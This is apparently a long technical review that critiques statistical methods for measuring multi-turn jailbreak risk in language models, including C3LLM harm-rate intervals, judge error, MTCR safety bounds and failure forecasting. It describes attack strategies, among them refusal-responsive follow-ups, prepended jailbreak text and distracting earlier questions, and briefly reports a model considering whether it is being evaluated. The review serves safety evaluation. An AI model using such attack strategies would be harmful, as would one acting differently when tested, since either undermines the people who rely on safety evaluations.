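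Error rates from another study are therefore a poor substitute for labels on the tester's own conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to report the size of the labelled sample and to justify any use of one sample for several models. The gap between 13% and 91% in *MultiBreak* shows how misleading a shared sample could be. A safe model may produce too few harmful conversations to estimate the judge's sensitivity, but when the harm rate is low, the correction depends mostly on specificity.

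### Separating the path, the reply and the judge

Two runs of the same specification can differ because the program drew different paths, the model gave different replies on the same path, or the judge labelled similar replies differently. The Clopper–Pearson interval reflects all three sources of randomness together, but can't show how much each contributes. It is an interval for the rate at which the judge flags conversations, which may differ from the rate at which harm occurs.

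Leaving the judge aside, let *H* be the probability that a conversation on a particular path turns harmful. *H* varies from path to path, and its average is the harm rate *p*. The variance of a single result then splits in two:

> *p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *H* between paths + average of *H*(1 − *H*)

The first term comes from the choice of path and the second from the model's replies. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how wording affects models' answers, uses the same kind of decomposition to separate the effects of question difficulty, prompt wording and variation between runs.

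Two models can both have a harm rate of 30% but fail in different ways. One always fails on 30% of the paths and never on the rest, while the other has a 30% chance of failing on each path. Fifty conversations on separately drawn paths can't distinguish them. Someone who tries the same path ten times has a 97% chance of getting a harmful reply from the second model, while repetition makes no difference with the first. But the first model's developers can find the dangerous paths and fix them.

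A tester can tell the models apart by running each path twice. The two results will always match for the first model and will differ on about 42% of paths for the second. When computing the interval, the tester must then count each pair as one observation. If the aim is only to estimate the harm rate, it is better to spend the money on new paths than on repeats.

Replies to a single prompt can vary a great deal. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, studied this with 100 harmful requests and three models. For each request, they started the reply with each of the 100 most likely first tokens and let the model finish it 100 times. Another language model then judged the replies, of which there were up to 10,000 per request.

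For many requests, the most likely opening led to no harmful reply in any of its trials. But for 34.5% to 68.1% of these requests, depending on the model, at least one other opening led to a harmful reply at least half the time. A tester who tried only the most likely opening would not have known about the others, even after seeing many safe replies.

The high-risk openings may be very unlikely in normal use. For Gemma 4, the average risk over all 100 openings was 14%, but it fell to 3.5% when Zhou and Wang weighted each opening by how often the model would choose it. The harm rate is also weighted by likelihood, because the model writes its replies in the usual way. A tester should therefore report the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Changing it can change the harm rate even if the paths stay the same.

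The choice of judge can matter more than the other sources of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed ratings from several judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark of single prompts. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Differences in how judges reacted to particular replies or to the wording of their instructions brought the total to 73%. A test with one judge and one set of instructions can't detect this variance, however many conversations it includes. The study found that using fewer test items and more judges reduced the standard error by 9% for the same budget.

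### Combining the results for many targets

C3LLM computes a separate interval for each harmful target. To summarise a category, Wang and colleagues take the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. The resulting range is not a 95% interval for the category as a whole.

Since every specification uses 50 conversations, a higher count of harmful ones always raises both ends of the interval. The median lower end and median upper end therefore give roughly the interval for the target with the middle count. If that target had 17 harmful conversations, the published range would be 21% to 49%. This range measures the uncertainty in testing one typical target, but not how much the targets differ or how precisely the tester knows the category average.

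Suppose three targets have 0, 1 and 40 harmful conversations out of 50 each. The median range is 0.1% to 10.6%, although the average rate across the targets is 27% and the third target's rate is about 80%.

The tester can estimate the average over a fixed list of targets by averaging the individual estimates, then calculate a new margin of error. With 40 targets and 50 conversations each, the margin is at most about 2.2 points in either direction. A claim about similar targets outside the list needs a wider margin because the choice of targets also adds random variation. If the true rates for the targets have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin is about 8 points, assuming the 40 targets are a random sample of the wider group.

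Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so up to two out of 40 separate intervals can be expected to miss it. A tester who wants 95% confidence that all 40 are correct can divide the 5% among them. For a target with no harmful conversations out of 50, this raises the upper bound from 7.1% to 13.7%.

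## Reading the published results for six language models

Wang and colleagues applied all four transition rules to six models: Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large (July 2024 version), DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier. Pairing each rule with each of 28 chemical and biological targets and 40 cybercrime targets gave 272 specifications per model. Each specification had 50 conversations of five turns, so each model produced 68,000 replies, and GPT-4o judged all of them.

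### The main results

The table shows the median lower and upper bounds of the 95% intervals for the harm rate, in per cent. Under the random-node rule, the program also put a known jailbreak text in front of some queries.

| Targets | Model | Random-node, with jailbreak text | Free-endpoint path | Target-endpoint path | Refusal-responsive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological | Nova Premier | 0.5–14 | 0.1–11 | 1.3–17 | 0.5–14 |
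| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–11 | 0.1–11 | 0.1–11 | 0.1–11 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 3–21 | 7–29 | 5–24 | 10–34 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 21–49 | 12–36 | 20–47 | 15–40 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 55–82 | 22–50 | 23–51 | 21–49 |
| | Mistral-Large | 55–82 | 32–61 | 43–72 | 45–74 |
| Cybercrime | Nova Premier | 0–7 | 0.1–11 | 0.1–11 | 0–7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21 | 12–37 | 20–47 | 20–47 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 9–31 | 23–51 | 31–60 | 32–61 |
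| | Llama-3.3-70B | 37–66 | 26–55 | 43–72 | 39–68 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94 | 47–75 | 54–81 | 54–81 |
| | Mistral-Large | 65–89 | 40–69 | 53–81 | 57–83 |

(For Llama's chemical and biological targets under the target-endpoint rule, the paper's table prints an upper end of 45.7% and its box plot 46.7%. The second figure matches a count of 16 harmful conversations out of 50, so it is the one used here.)

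Each range roughly describes the model's middle target. DeepSeek's 72% to 94% corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50, and Claude's 0.1% to 11% to one. Gaps like this are far too large to be chance. DeepSeek and Mistral are too close to rank, and their order changes with the rule and the domain.

Claude's estimated harm rate varies greatly by domain. Its median is 2% for chemical or biological targets under every rule, but reaches 32% for cybercrime targets under two of them. All the models except Nova have higher rates for cybercrime under the three rules without jailbreak text. Their training may cover weapons more thoroughly than hacking, or the judge may be more likely to flag an ordinary explanation of how software works. The published results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

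In their introduction, Wang and colleagues name Claude as the safest model, but Nova's cybercrime medians are lower under all four rules. They attribute Nova's low rates largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content. The comparison is therefore partly between a model with a filter and models that may have run without one. This is fair for choosing a product but less informative about how well each model learned to refuse. Three of the paper's six authors work at Amazon, which makes Nova, and a gift from Amazon Research supported the work.

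The paper also describes Nova's risk as consistently low, but its own baseline comparison casts doubt on this. In 52 of Nova's 112 chemical and biological specifications, the lower end of the interval was more than five percentage points above the share of single queries that drew a harmful reply. That share can't be negative, so the lower end was above 5%, which requires at least seven harmful conversations out of 50. This means Nova had an estimated harm rate of 14% or more in nearly half of these specifications, although its medians correspond to between one and three harmful conversations. The medians are low because slightly more than half of the targets have very low rates. Fifty-two is also the highest count that the published medians allow, so it is worth checking against the raw data.

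The abstract of *How catastrophic is your LLM?* reports lower bounds "as high as 70%" for the worst model. This figure comes from the rule with jailbreak text. Without that text, the highest median lower bound is 57%, for Mistral under the refusal-responsive rule.

### The third domain

Wang and colleagues also tested HarmBench's category of illegal activities. To save time and computation, they left out Nova and used 30 targets for Claude, gpt-oss and Llama, and the first ten for Mistral and DeepSeek. Claude's highest median range was 0.5% to 14%, and gpt-oss's was 1.3% to 17%. Under the three rules without jailbreak text, the ranges were between 9% and 38% for Llama, 15% and 49% for DeepSeek, and 23% and 65% for Mistral.

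The paper reports that the bounds for Claude and gpt-oss are lower here than in both main domains. This is true of gpt-oss, but only partly true of Claude. Claude's bounds are lower here than for cybercrime, but two of its four ranges are slightly higher than for chemical and biological targets.

The paper also suggests that Claude may be acceptable in this domain, within the setting studied, but the evidence for that is rather thin. The upper end for a typical target is 14%, which is compatible with one harmful conversation in ten, and half the targets could be worse.

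### Comparing the rules

Restricting the last query to the neighbourhood of the harmful target usually raised the harm rate. The median range was higher under the target-endpoint rule than under the free-endpoint rule in nine of the 12 combinations of model and main domain, identical in two and lower in one. The paper says "consistently", but the estimate for the middle target fell from 16% to 12% for gpt-oss on chemical and biological targets. The largest increase was from 40% to 58%, for Llama on cybercrime. In the third domain, the restriction raised the range for four of five models.

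Comparing the two rules target by target would be more precise than comparing their medians. Both rules use the same 68 graphs, so a tester can subtract one estimate from the other for each target and average the differences, which removes the variation between easy and hard targets.

The refusal-responsive rule had no clear advantage over the target-endpoint rule. Its median range was higher in four combinations, the same in three and lower in five. Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal-responsive rule exploits the refusals of safer models, and it did raise Claude's rate on cybercrime to 32%, from 23% under the free-endpoint rule. But the target-endpoint rule, which doesn't use the model's replies, also produced a rate of 32%.

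The random-node results are the hardest to interpret, because the jailbreak text and the lack of links between queries could each explain a difference from the path rules. DeepSeek and Mistral have their highest rates under the random-node rule in all three domains, while Claude and gpt-oss have their lowest rates under it on cybercrime. Perhaps the jailbreak text made those two models more likely to refuse, or perhaps they are more likely to give harmful replies when the questions follow on from one another. To find out, a tester would need to run both random queries and paths, each with and without the jailbreak text.

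In one ablation, Wang and colleagues varied the probability of adding the jailbreak text from 0 to 1 for five models on a single target. The bounds generally rose for DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama, usually peaking at probabilities between 0.6 and 1. Llama's bounds dipped slightly as the probability approached 1, which the researchers think may be because very frequent jailbreak text is conspicuous. At a probability of 0.4, 92% of five-turn conversations already contain the text at least once, so any increase at higher probabilities must come mostly from adding it to more of the turns.

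The bounds for Claude and gpt-oss stayed low and flat, so the text seems to have made little difference to either model on this target. That makes the missing links a more likely reason for their low random-node rates on cybercrime. The evidence is weak, because a rate that starts low has little room to fall. The setting with a probability of 0 is the plain random-node rule, but its results cover only this one target.

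In another experiment on a single target, the simulated user followed the refusal-responsive rule and added jailbreak text to the next query after each refusal. The intervals were 76% to 95% for Mistral, 45% to 74% for both DeepSeek and Llama, 21% to 49% for Claude and 15% to 40% for gpt-oss. The paper gives no results for the same target without the jailbreak text, so readers can't tell how much the text raised the risk.

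### What the baselines measure

Wang and colleagues compared their intervals with two simpler tests. In the single-turn baseline, they sent each of a target's 100 queries in a new conversation and recorded the share that drew a harmful reply. In the multi-turn baseline, they sent the 20 original five-question sequences, with the questions in the order the generators wrote them, and recorded the share of sequences with a harmful reply. They counted how often the lower end of C3LLM's interval exceeded the baseline by more than five percentage points.

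| Model | Chemical and biological: beats single queries | Chemical and biological: beats fixed sequences | Cybercrime: beats single queries | Cybercrime: beats fixed sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nova Premier | 52 | 3 | 44 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 1 | 95 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51 | 1 | 110 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 14 | 143 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 29 | 157 | 22 |
| Mistral-Large | 100 | 30 | 151 | 38 |
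| Total possible | 112 | 112 | 160 | 160 |

The paper calls these counts of scenarios, but one domain has only 28 scenarios and the other has 40. The numbers make sense only as counts of specifications, with four rules for each scenario.

C3LLM's lower bound exceeded the single-turn baseline in about two-thirds of all specifications. Wang and colleagues conclude that single-turn tests substantially underestimate risk. However, a five-turn conversation gives the model five chances to fail. If each query carries a constant 10% risk, the harm rate per conversation is 41%, and testing fifty conversations would typically give a lower bound of 26% or more. That is well above the baseline, even though the conversation did not make the model less safe.

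The researchers could correct for this without sending any more messages, by looking up the replies that each sampled path's five queries received when sent separately. The share of paths with at least one harmful reply is what the harm rate would be if context made no difference. (For the random-node rule, the separate queries would need the same jailbreak text.)

The fixed sequences are a better baseline because they also have five turns. C3LLM's lower bound was higher than their result in about one in ten specifications overall. On cybercrime, this happened in at most 38 of 160 specifications for any model. The paper interprets these cases as a sign that fixed sequences can significantly underestimate risk.

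Some of these cases are probably due to chance. Suppose the true rate is 60% for both the random paths and the fixed sequences, and each of the 20 sequences runs once. The lower end of C3LLM's interval is about 15 points below its estimate, so the estimate has to exceed the baseline by about 20 points to count. Random variation could produce a gap that large in up to about 6% of specifications, or ten in 160. Mistral's count of 38 is well above ten, while gpt-oss's 2 and Nova's 0 are below it.

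The jailbreak text could account for many of the others, since the fixed sequences don't include it. A quarter of the specifications use the random-node rule, 28 in the chemical and biological domain and 40 in cybercrime. Only two of the 12 counts against the fixed sequences exceed the number for their domain, by one and by two. For DeepSeek and Mistral, whose random-node rates are much higher than their path rates, nearly all the cases may come from this rule. For Claude on cybercrime, the path rules are a more likely source. A breakdown of the cases by rule would show whether these explanations are right.

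These results don't show that fixed sequences are just as good. The test is strict because the lower bound must exceed the baseline by five points, so a specification that fails it could still have a higher harm rate than the baseline. But the paper doesn't report how often the baseline exceeded the upper end of the interval, so we don't know whether random paths produce more or less harm on average than the original scripts. The interval and the wider range of conversations are better reasons than these counts to use C3LLM.

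### Distraction and context

Wang and colleagues noticed two patterns when they read the transcripts. In the first, a model refused a question when it was asked alone but answered it when it was asked among other questions, which they call distractors. They show one example each from Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss.

In the second pattern, the model answered the question when it was asked alone, but the answer was too general or confused to reveal the target. Once earlier turns supplied the missing subject, the answer became specific enough for the judge to flag. The paper's examples come from Claude, DeepSeek and Llama.

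Both patterns are plausible, but the paper gives no counts, and choosing examples from harmful conversations can produce the first pattern by chance. Suppose a model refuses a question half the time, regardless of what came before it. If a tester repeatedly asks the question once alone and once in a conversation, about a quarter of the pairs will show a refusal alone and an answer in the conversation. Another quarter will show the opposite, but a tester who picks examples only from harmful conversations will not see them.

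The examples of distraction also come from the target-endpoint rule, which links each question to one of similar meaning. In one example, the question before the refused one is on the same subject, so it may have given the model context as well as distracting it.

A controlled test of distraction would keep the final question the same and vary only what comes before it. At the bakery, the tester could use the self-contained version of T, "How much of each ingredient goes into this bakery's glaze, and in what order?" The tester would ask it alone, after A and B, after two questions about trains, and after a single long message on some other harmless subject. The train questions would test whether unrelated questions are enough to distract the model, and the long message would test whether the length of the conversation matters more than the number of questions. Reliably detecting a change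 from 50% to 60% takes about 400 runs per condition.

To test context, the tester could ask the model both the original T, "How much of each ingredient, and in what order?", and the self-contained version, each alone and after D, which asks about the glaze. If D makes only the original T more dangerous, the earlier turn only told the model what the question was about. If D makes both versions more dangerous, the conversation is also weakening the model's refusals. In both tests, the judge should record refusals separately from harmful answers, since distraction is supposed to reduce refusals and context is supposed to make the answers more specific.

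If unrelated earlier questions make a model more likely to give harmful replies, developers need to train it on long, mixed conversations. If earlier messages only clarify what a question means, a filter that rewrites each question to stand alone before checking it might prevent most of the harmful replies.

### Does a 40% harm rate mean 40% of the sequences?

Wang and colleagues claim that a lower bound of 0.4 means at least 40% of all sequences can trigger harm. This is right for their example, which combines queries uniformly, because the harm rate is then the average risk over all sequences. No sequence can have a risk above 100%, so an average of 40% requires at least 40% of them to have some risk. The true share could be much higher, since all sequences could trigger harm if each had a 40% risk.

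With unequal probabilities, the guaranteed share is smaller. Let *N* be the number of possible sequences, and let *c* be the probability of the most likely one multiplied by *N*, so that *c* = 1 when all are equally likely. Then

> share of sequences that can trigger harm ≥ harm rate / *c*

because the harmful sequences together have to account for at least the harm rate, and each can contribute at most *c*/*N*.

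In three-turn conversations at the bakery, the target-endpoint rule gives a harm rate of 60% when the target set is D and T. Two of the five paths that end in D or T produce the recipe, a share of 40%. The most likely path has a probability of 0.3, so *c* is 1.5, and 60% divided by 1.5 is also 40%.

In a graph of 100 queries, the gap can be far wider. A five-turn path with ten options at each of its four steps is 256 times as likely as one with 40 options at each step, if the last queries of both paths are equally likely. The gap is widest for a model that fails mainly in sparsely linked parts of the graph.

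Of the four rules in the main experiment, only the random-node rule is certain to draw every sequence of queries with equal probability. Some of those sequences may be harmful only when the program adds jailbreak text. Each published harm rate is therefore best read as the probability of harm under the rule used.

### Newer models

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes the proprietary models it tested as those available at the time of the study. The results show how the method behaves, but they are not a guide to choosing a model today.

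No published study appears to have repeated C3LLM's tests on later models. *Lumos* rewrites the path rule as a program, but its main results concern other risks. It finds, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B), a small open-weight model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. It also reports that Qwen-VL, which accepts images as input, gives incorrect and unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain.

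Some evidence suggests that the difference between single questions and conversations has persisted. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), which tests closed models by a different method, reports that a model with a headline attack success rate of 2.19% failed 11.16% of multi-turn attacks.

Newer models may also recognise a safety test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that the company has published little about how such awareness changes the model's behaviour.

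## Graphs of conversation states instead of queries

The nodes of a query graph are questions, so two conversations with the same questions follow the same path even if the model refused every question in one and gave harmful information in the other. In a graph of conversation states, each node represents the state of the whole conversation, including the model's replies. Each link is labelled with the probability of moving from one state to another, which testers estimate by running conversations and counting how often each move occurs.

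The complete transcript always contains enough information to serve as a state, because the model's next reply depends only on the transcript and the user's next message. But almost every transcript is unique, so there would be too few repeats to estimate probabilities by counting. A useful state graph has to group transcripts, and its predictions go wrong if the grouping ignores something that affects later replies.

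### Safe, leaking and unsafe replies

The simplest grouping keeps only the label of the latest reply. *TAF-MED*, the study of users who intend to treat themselves, ran 500 scripted three-turn conversations with each of eight models and used GPT-4o to label every reply. A reply is leaking if it reveals relevant information about medicines without recommending one, and unsafe if it recommends or confirms a treatment, gives a dose or helps the user obtain the drug.

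A transition matrix shows how often each label follows every other label. The second half of this table comes from adding up the study's counts for all 27 possible sequences of three labels.

| Turns | Current reply | Next is safe | Next is leaking | Next is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First to second | Safe (2,915) | 37.5% | 8.9% | 53.7% |
| | Leaking (31) | 29.0% | 6.5% | 64.5% |
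| | Unsafe (1,054) | 7.7% | 3.5% | 88.8% |
| Second to third | Safe (1,182) | 77.5% | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| | Leaking (297) | 40.7% | 22.6% | 36.7% |
| | Unsafe (2,521) | 19.6% | 6.2% | 74.2% |

A leak on the second turn seems to be a warning sign, because an unsafe reply is three times as likely to follow it as to follow a safe reply. However, GPT-4o was not good at recognising leaks. Two physicians checked a sample of replies and judged 34 of the 72 that GPT-4o had labelled as leaking to be unsafe.

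The matrix also averages over the user's follow-up questions. After a safe first reply, the share of unsafe second replies ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on the type of follow-up question. A different set of follow-up questions would therefore give a different matrix for the same models.

### When one step of memory is enough

A Markov chain built from these labels assumes that only the latest one matters, which can fail in the imaginary bakery model. Suppose the model's answer to D, which mentions sugar and butter, counts as a leak, and a user asks D, then A, then T. The reply to A is safe, so the chain treats the conversation as if the leak had never happened, but the model still gives the recipe in reply to T. Under the random-node rule, the third reply is unsafe one time in three if the first was a leak and the second was safe, but never if the first two were both safe.

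The counts in *TAF-MED* allow the same check on real models. Among conversations with an unsafe second reply, the third reply was also unsafe in 66% of those whose first reply was safe and 88% of those whose first reply was unsafe. All eight models show this gap, so it isn't just a result of pooling safer models with less safe ones. It could still reflect differences between the scenarios, because a scenario that draws one unsafe reply may be likely to draw more.

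This extra memory does not affect the harm rate, which depends only on conversations that have not yet failed. A one-step chain with a separate matrix for each step predicts that 71.7% of conversations will contain an unsafe reply, and the actual figure is 71.6%. This is an easy test, because the probabilities come from the same conversations. Using the first matrix for both steps gives 85%, because it wrongly assumes that the probabilities stay the same from turn to turn.

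He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, did use one matrix for every turn. They asked multiple-choice questions and then challenged each answer up to nine times with a phrase such as "Think again", adding no new information. Their chain has two states, right and wrong. If *f* is the chance that a right answer turns wrong and *g* the chance that a wrong one turns right, then

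> share right next turn = share right now × (1 − *f*) + share wrong now × *g*
>
> long-run share right = *g* / (*f* + *g*)

With *f* at 10% and *g* at 5%, accuracy drifts towards 33% from any starting point. The team estimated *f* and *g* on 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. For mathematics questions followed by "Think again", the prediction for the tenth turn was off by 0.38 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The error for Gemini is fairly large, given that its accuracy fell by at most 10.6 points.

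Even a perfect match on average accuracy wouldn't show that the chain describes individual conversations. Suppose half of all answers are right at every turn and 10% change between right and wrong from one turn to the next. Every answer could have the same 10% chance of changing, or 80% of answers could never change while the other 20% are right or wrong with equal probability at each turn. Both cases give the same chain and the same average accuracy. But among answers that start out right, 61% go wrong at least once in the next nine turns in the first case, compared with 20% in the second. A harm rate also counts conversations in which a harmful reply occurs at least once, so the chain can misestimate it for the same reason.

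Refusals seem to persist from turn to turn. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) ran conversations with three open-weight models in which each question resembled the one before. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. If each reply depended only on whether the model had refused the previous turn, this 57-point gap would shrink to 32 points after two turns and 19 after three. The team found that the latest turn had the most influence, but the two turns before it also had some.

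Much of this persistence may come from similarity between the questions. A model that refuses one dangerous request will probably refuse a similar one, even if it has no memory of the first. For one of the models, Simhi and colleagues kept the question fixed and varied only the previous state. The gap was then 17 points on SORRY-Bench and 5 on another set of unsafe requests. Conversations drawn from a query graph have the same problem, because the graph links similar questions.

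A one-step chain is therefore adequate if conversations in the same state have similar futures, regardless of their past, and if the probabilities are stable or the tester estimates them separately for each turn. If splitting a row by the previous label clearly changes the probabilities, the tester can store the last two labels in each node. That turns three nodes into nine and leaves fewer observations for each node.

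### A worst-case bound from clusters

Reply labels describe what a model typically does. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) instead presents MTCR, a framework meant to give a lower bound on the probability that a model stays safe for *k* turns against the worst attacker the framework's rules allow. C3LLM's interval, by contrast, is for an average over sampled conversations.

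The starting point is simple. Let *p* be the lowest probability, over all safe states and all permitted messages, that the conversation stays safe for one more turn. Then

> probability of staying safe for *k* turns ≥ *p*ᵏ

If *p* is 0.95, the bound falls below 0.9 after three turns, to 0.60 after 10, and to 0.08 after 50. When turns are independent and equally risky, *p*ᵏ is the exact probability, so a better bound requires some knowledge of how states follow one another.

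In MTCR, this knowledge comes from clusters. Liu and colleagues convert 500 harmless conversations into vectors, each representing the full dialogue so far, and sort them into four clusters of nearby vectors. For each cluster, they estimate the probability that the next turn is safe and stays in the cluster. For each possible move between clusters, they estimate the probability that the turn is safe. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives a bound for that path, and the lowest product over all paths is the bound for the model.

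Suppose the bakery's conversations form two clusters, one about the shop and one about baking. A turn that stays in the shop cluster is safe with probability 0.98, and a turn that stays in the baking cluster is safe with probability 0.90. A move from shop to baking is safe with probability 0.80, and a move from baking to shop is safe with probability 0.95. The conversation starts in the shop cluster.

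| After turn | Lowest product ending in shop | Lowest product ending in baking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.608 |

The program computes each entry using only the row above. For baking on turn 3, it compares staying there (0.72 × 0.90 = 0.648) with arriving from shop (0.76 × 0.80 = 0.608) and keeps the lower product. The worst path goes to baking, back to shop and to baking again, so the bound is 61%. Using *p* = 0.80 for every turn would give 51%. The clusters help because the user can't make the most dangerous move twice in a row.

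This technique, called dynamic programming, saves more work on larger problems. With four clusters and ten turns, there are 4¹⁰ paths, or about a million, but the program computes only about 160 products.

### What MTCR reports

The main experiments covered six models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The observed figures below come from 100 conversations per setting. Each conversation followed a fixed script that moved gradually from harmless questions to a harmful request, with small random typing errors.

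| Model | Turns | *p*ᵏ | MTCR bound | Observed safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| | 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 42% | 51% | 74% |
| | 10 | 18% | 28% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| | 10 | 8% | 13% | 38% |
| | 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 22% | 28% | 46% |
| | 10 | 5% | 8% | 30% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the bounds hold in practice, since observed safety was above the bound in every setting. That is a weak test, because a bound of zero would pass it too. A worst-case bound has to hold against the most effective permitted attack, but the test used a fixed script that doesn't react to the model. They acknowledge that this script is weaker than the adaptive attack it imitates.

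They also state that the 95% intervals for observed safety extend at most five points either way, but with 100 conversations, an observed rate of 55% has a Clopper–Pearson interval of 45% to 65%.

### Problems with the guarantee

The formal guarantee covers only messages that differ from a reference message by up to five character insertions, deletions or substitutions. At best, it covers a user who follows a script and makes typing mistakes, but not one who asks a new question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the method to changes in meaning, but that would require a single-turn guarantee for such changes.

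The inputs to the calculation are estimates too. The theorem requires the lowest probability of a safe reply across every state in a cluster and every permitted message. The experiments instead use the share of safe replies to 100 randomly altered prompts per cluster, which is an average and can be much higher than the minimum. Sampling error also compounds over turns. Even if all 100 replies are safe, the lower end of the 95% interval for that rate is 96.4%, so the guarantee over ten turns can't exceed 69% (0.964 to the tenth power) with that sample size.

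The clusters may also miss important conversations, because they come from harmless chats and the researchers note that attacks may lead to states outside them. Each cluster's boundary leaves out the most distant tenth of its conversations, although the theorem requires the clusters to include every safe state. The encoder is the same as C3LLM's and has a 256-token limit, so the vector will stop changing after a turn or two unless the program splits or shortens the transcript first.

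MTCR's second proposed improvement, persistence, uses a safety margin, the distance between a conversation's vector and the unsafe region. A model has persistence rate β if, from any safe state and against any permitted attacker, the next state is safe and keeps a set fraction of the margin with probability at least β. Liu and colleagues show that such a model stays safe for *k* turns with probability at least β*ᵏ*, which they say improves on *p*ᵏ whenever β is greater than *p*.

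By definition, β can't be greater than *p*, because every turn that is safe and keeps its margin is also a safe turn. The persistence bound is therefore valid but never better than *p*ᵏ. For Llama-2, the paper reports β as 0.79 and *p* as 0.78. The difference is small enough that it could easily come from sampling error, and it can't reflect a real advantage of the persistence bound.

A third formula combines persistence with the clusters. Multiplied out, it equals the cluster bound times a factor of β for each move between clusters. Since β is at most 1, the combined bound can't be higher than the cluster bound alone. But the paper reports higher values for the combination than for the clusters alone, 0.36 versus 0.34 at five turns and 0.13 versus 0.11 at ten, so the published numbers can't all follow from the published formulas.

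The paper's numerical example is also inconsistent. It sets *p* to 0.9 and the safety of moves between clusters to 0.7, although *p* is the minimum over all cases, including those moves. Correcting this wouldn't weaken the cluster method. If moves are 90% safe, its 20-turn bound rises from 0.24 to 0.52. A more serious problem is that the example assumes only three moves in 20 turns. Nothing in it prevents an attacker from changing clusters on every turn, which would lower the bound to 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%.

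The printed algorithm also has a mistake. It gives a value of 0 to every cluster where the conversation can't start, then repeatedly takes the minimum, so the cluster bound always comes out as 0. Starting those clusters at infinity would fix this. The published bounds aren't zero, so the researchers presumably ran a different version.

The cluster theorem is sound when its inputs are true minimums and the clusters cover every safe state. It could then improve on *p*ᵏ when the most dangerous moves can't be repeated on every turn. But the experiments don't supply such inputs, so the 55% figure for GPT-4o is better treated as a rough model-based estimate than as a guarantee.

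### The same question after a different history

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the state of a conversation affects safety. In its framework, STAR, a second language model plays the user for up to seven turns. GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 to 5, and a conversation fails if any reply scores 5. The paper tested five older models on 50 HarmBench requests and found failure rates of 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85.5% for Llama-3-70B, 89.0% for Llama-3-8B, 94.5% for GPT-4o and 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

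The most useful experiment kept the final query fixed and changed the history before it. Shuffling the earlier turns made the model much less likely to comply, although the content was the same. Removing some of them also reduced compliance, as did inserting a refusal, particularly late in the conversation. If the original histories came from successful attacks, as seems likely, almost any change would tend to reduce compliance somewhat. Still, the shuffling result suggests that a state should record the order of the turns as well as their content, and C3LLM's state leaves out the order.

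Removing the history altogether lowered the failure rate for Llama-3-8B on a second benchmark by 25.5 points, from 94% with the full framework. Li and colleagues conclude that the failures fundamentally rely on accumulated history. This seems too strong, because about two-thirds of the requests still led to failure without any history.

For the same model, the researchers also measured an internal signal associated with refusal. It fell from 2.35 for a direct harmful request to 0.13 after the first turn of a STAR conversation, and to about zero by the third. Different wording may explain some of the first drop, but the measurement suggests that nodes could also be based on the model's internal activity. Testers can build such a graph only for models whose internal activity they can inspect.

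### Forecasting failure from a partial conversation

A program can learn to predict failure from the whole transcript so far instead of sorting conversations into a few states. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, trained a system called RECAST to do this. After each turn, RECAST estimates the probability that the first harmful reply will come in exactly one, two or three turns, or not within three. These estimates form a short hazard curve for a single conversation. RECAST gives a warning if the first three probabilities add up to more than a threshold.

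RECAST warned of 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. It caught 77.1% of chemical and biological failures with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, and 94.3% of privacy failures with a rate of 24.6%. The share of failures it caught rose from 79.4% in conversations of three turns or fewer to 93.2% in those of eight turns or more, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 5.3% to 19.3%.

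The system combines recent turns with older ones. Without the part that retrieves older context, it caught only 80.8% of failures, and false alarms rose to 18.3%. This is further evidence that the latest reply alone lacks useful information, although removing any part of a trained system may make it worse.

Half of the conversations in the dataset were harmful, which makes the warnings look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If one conversation in a hundred became harmful, RECAST would correctly flag about 88 out of every 10,000 conversations and raise around 1,200 false alarms, so about one warning in 15 would be right.

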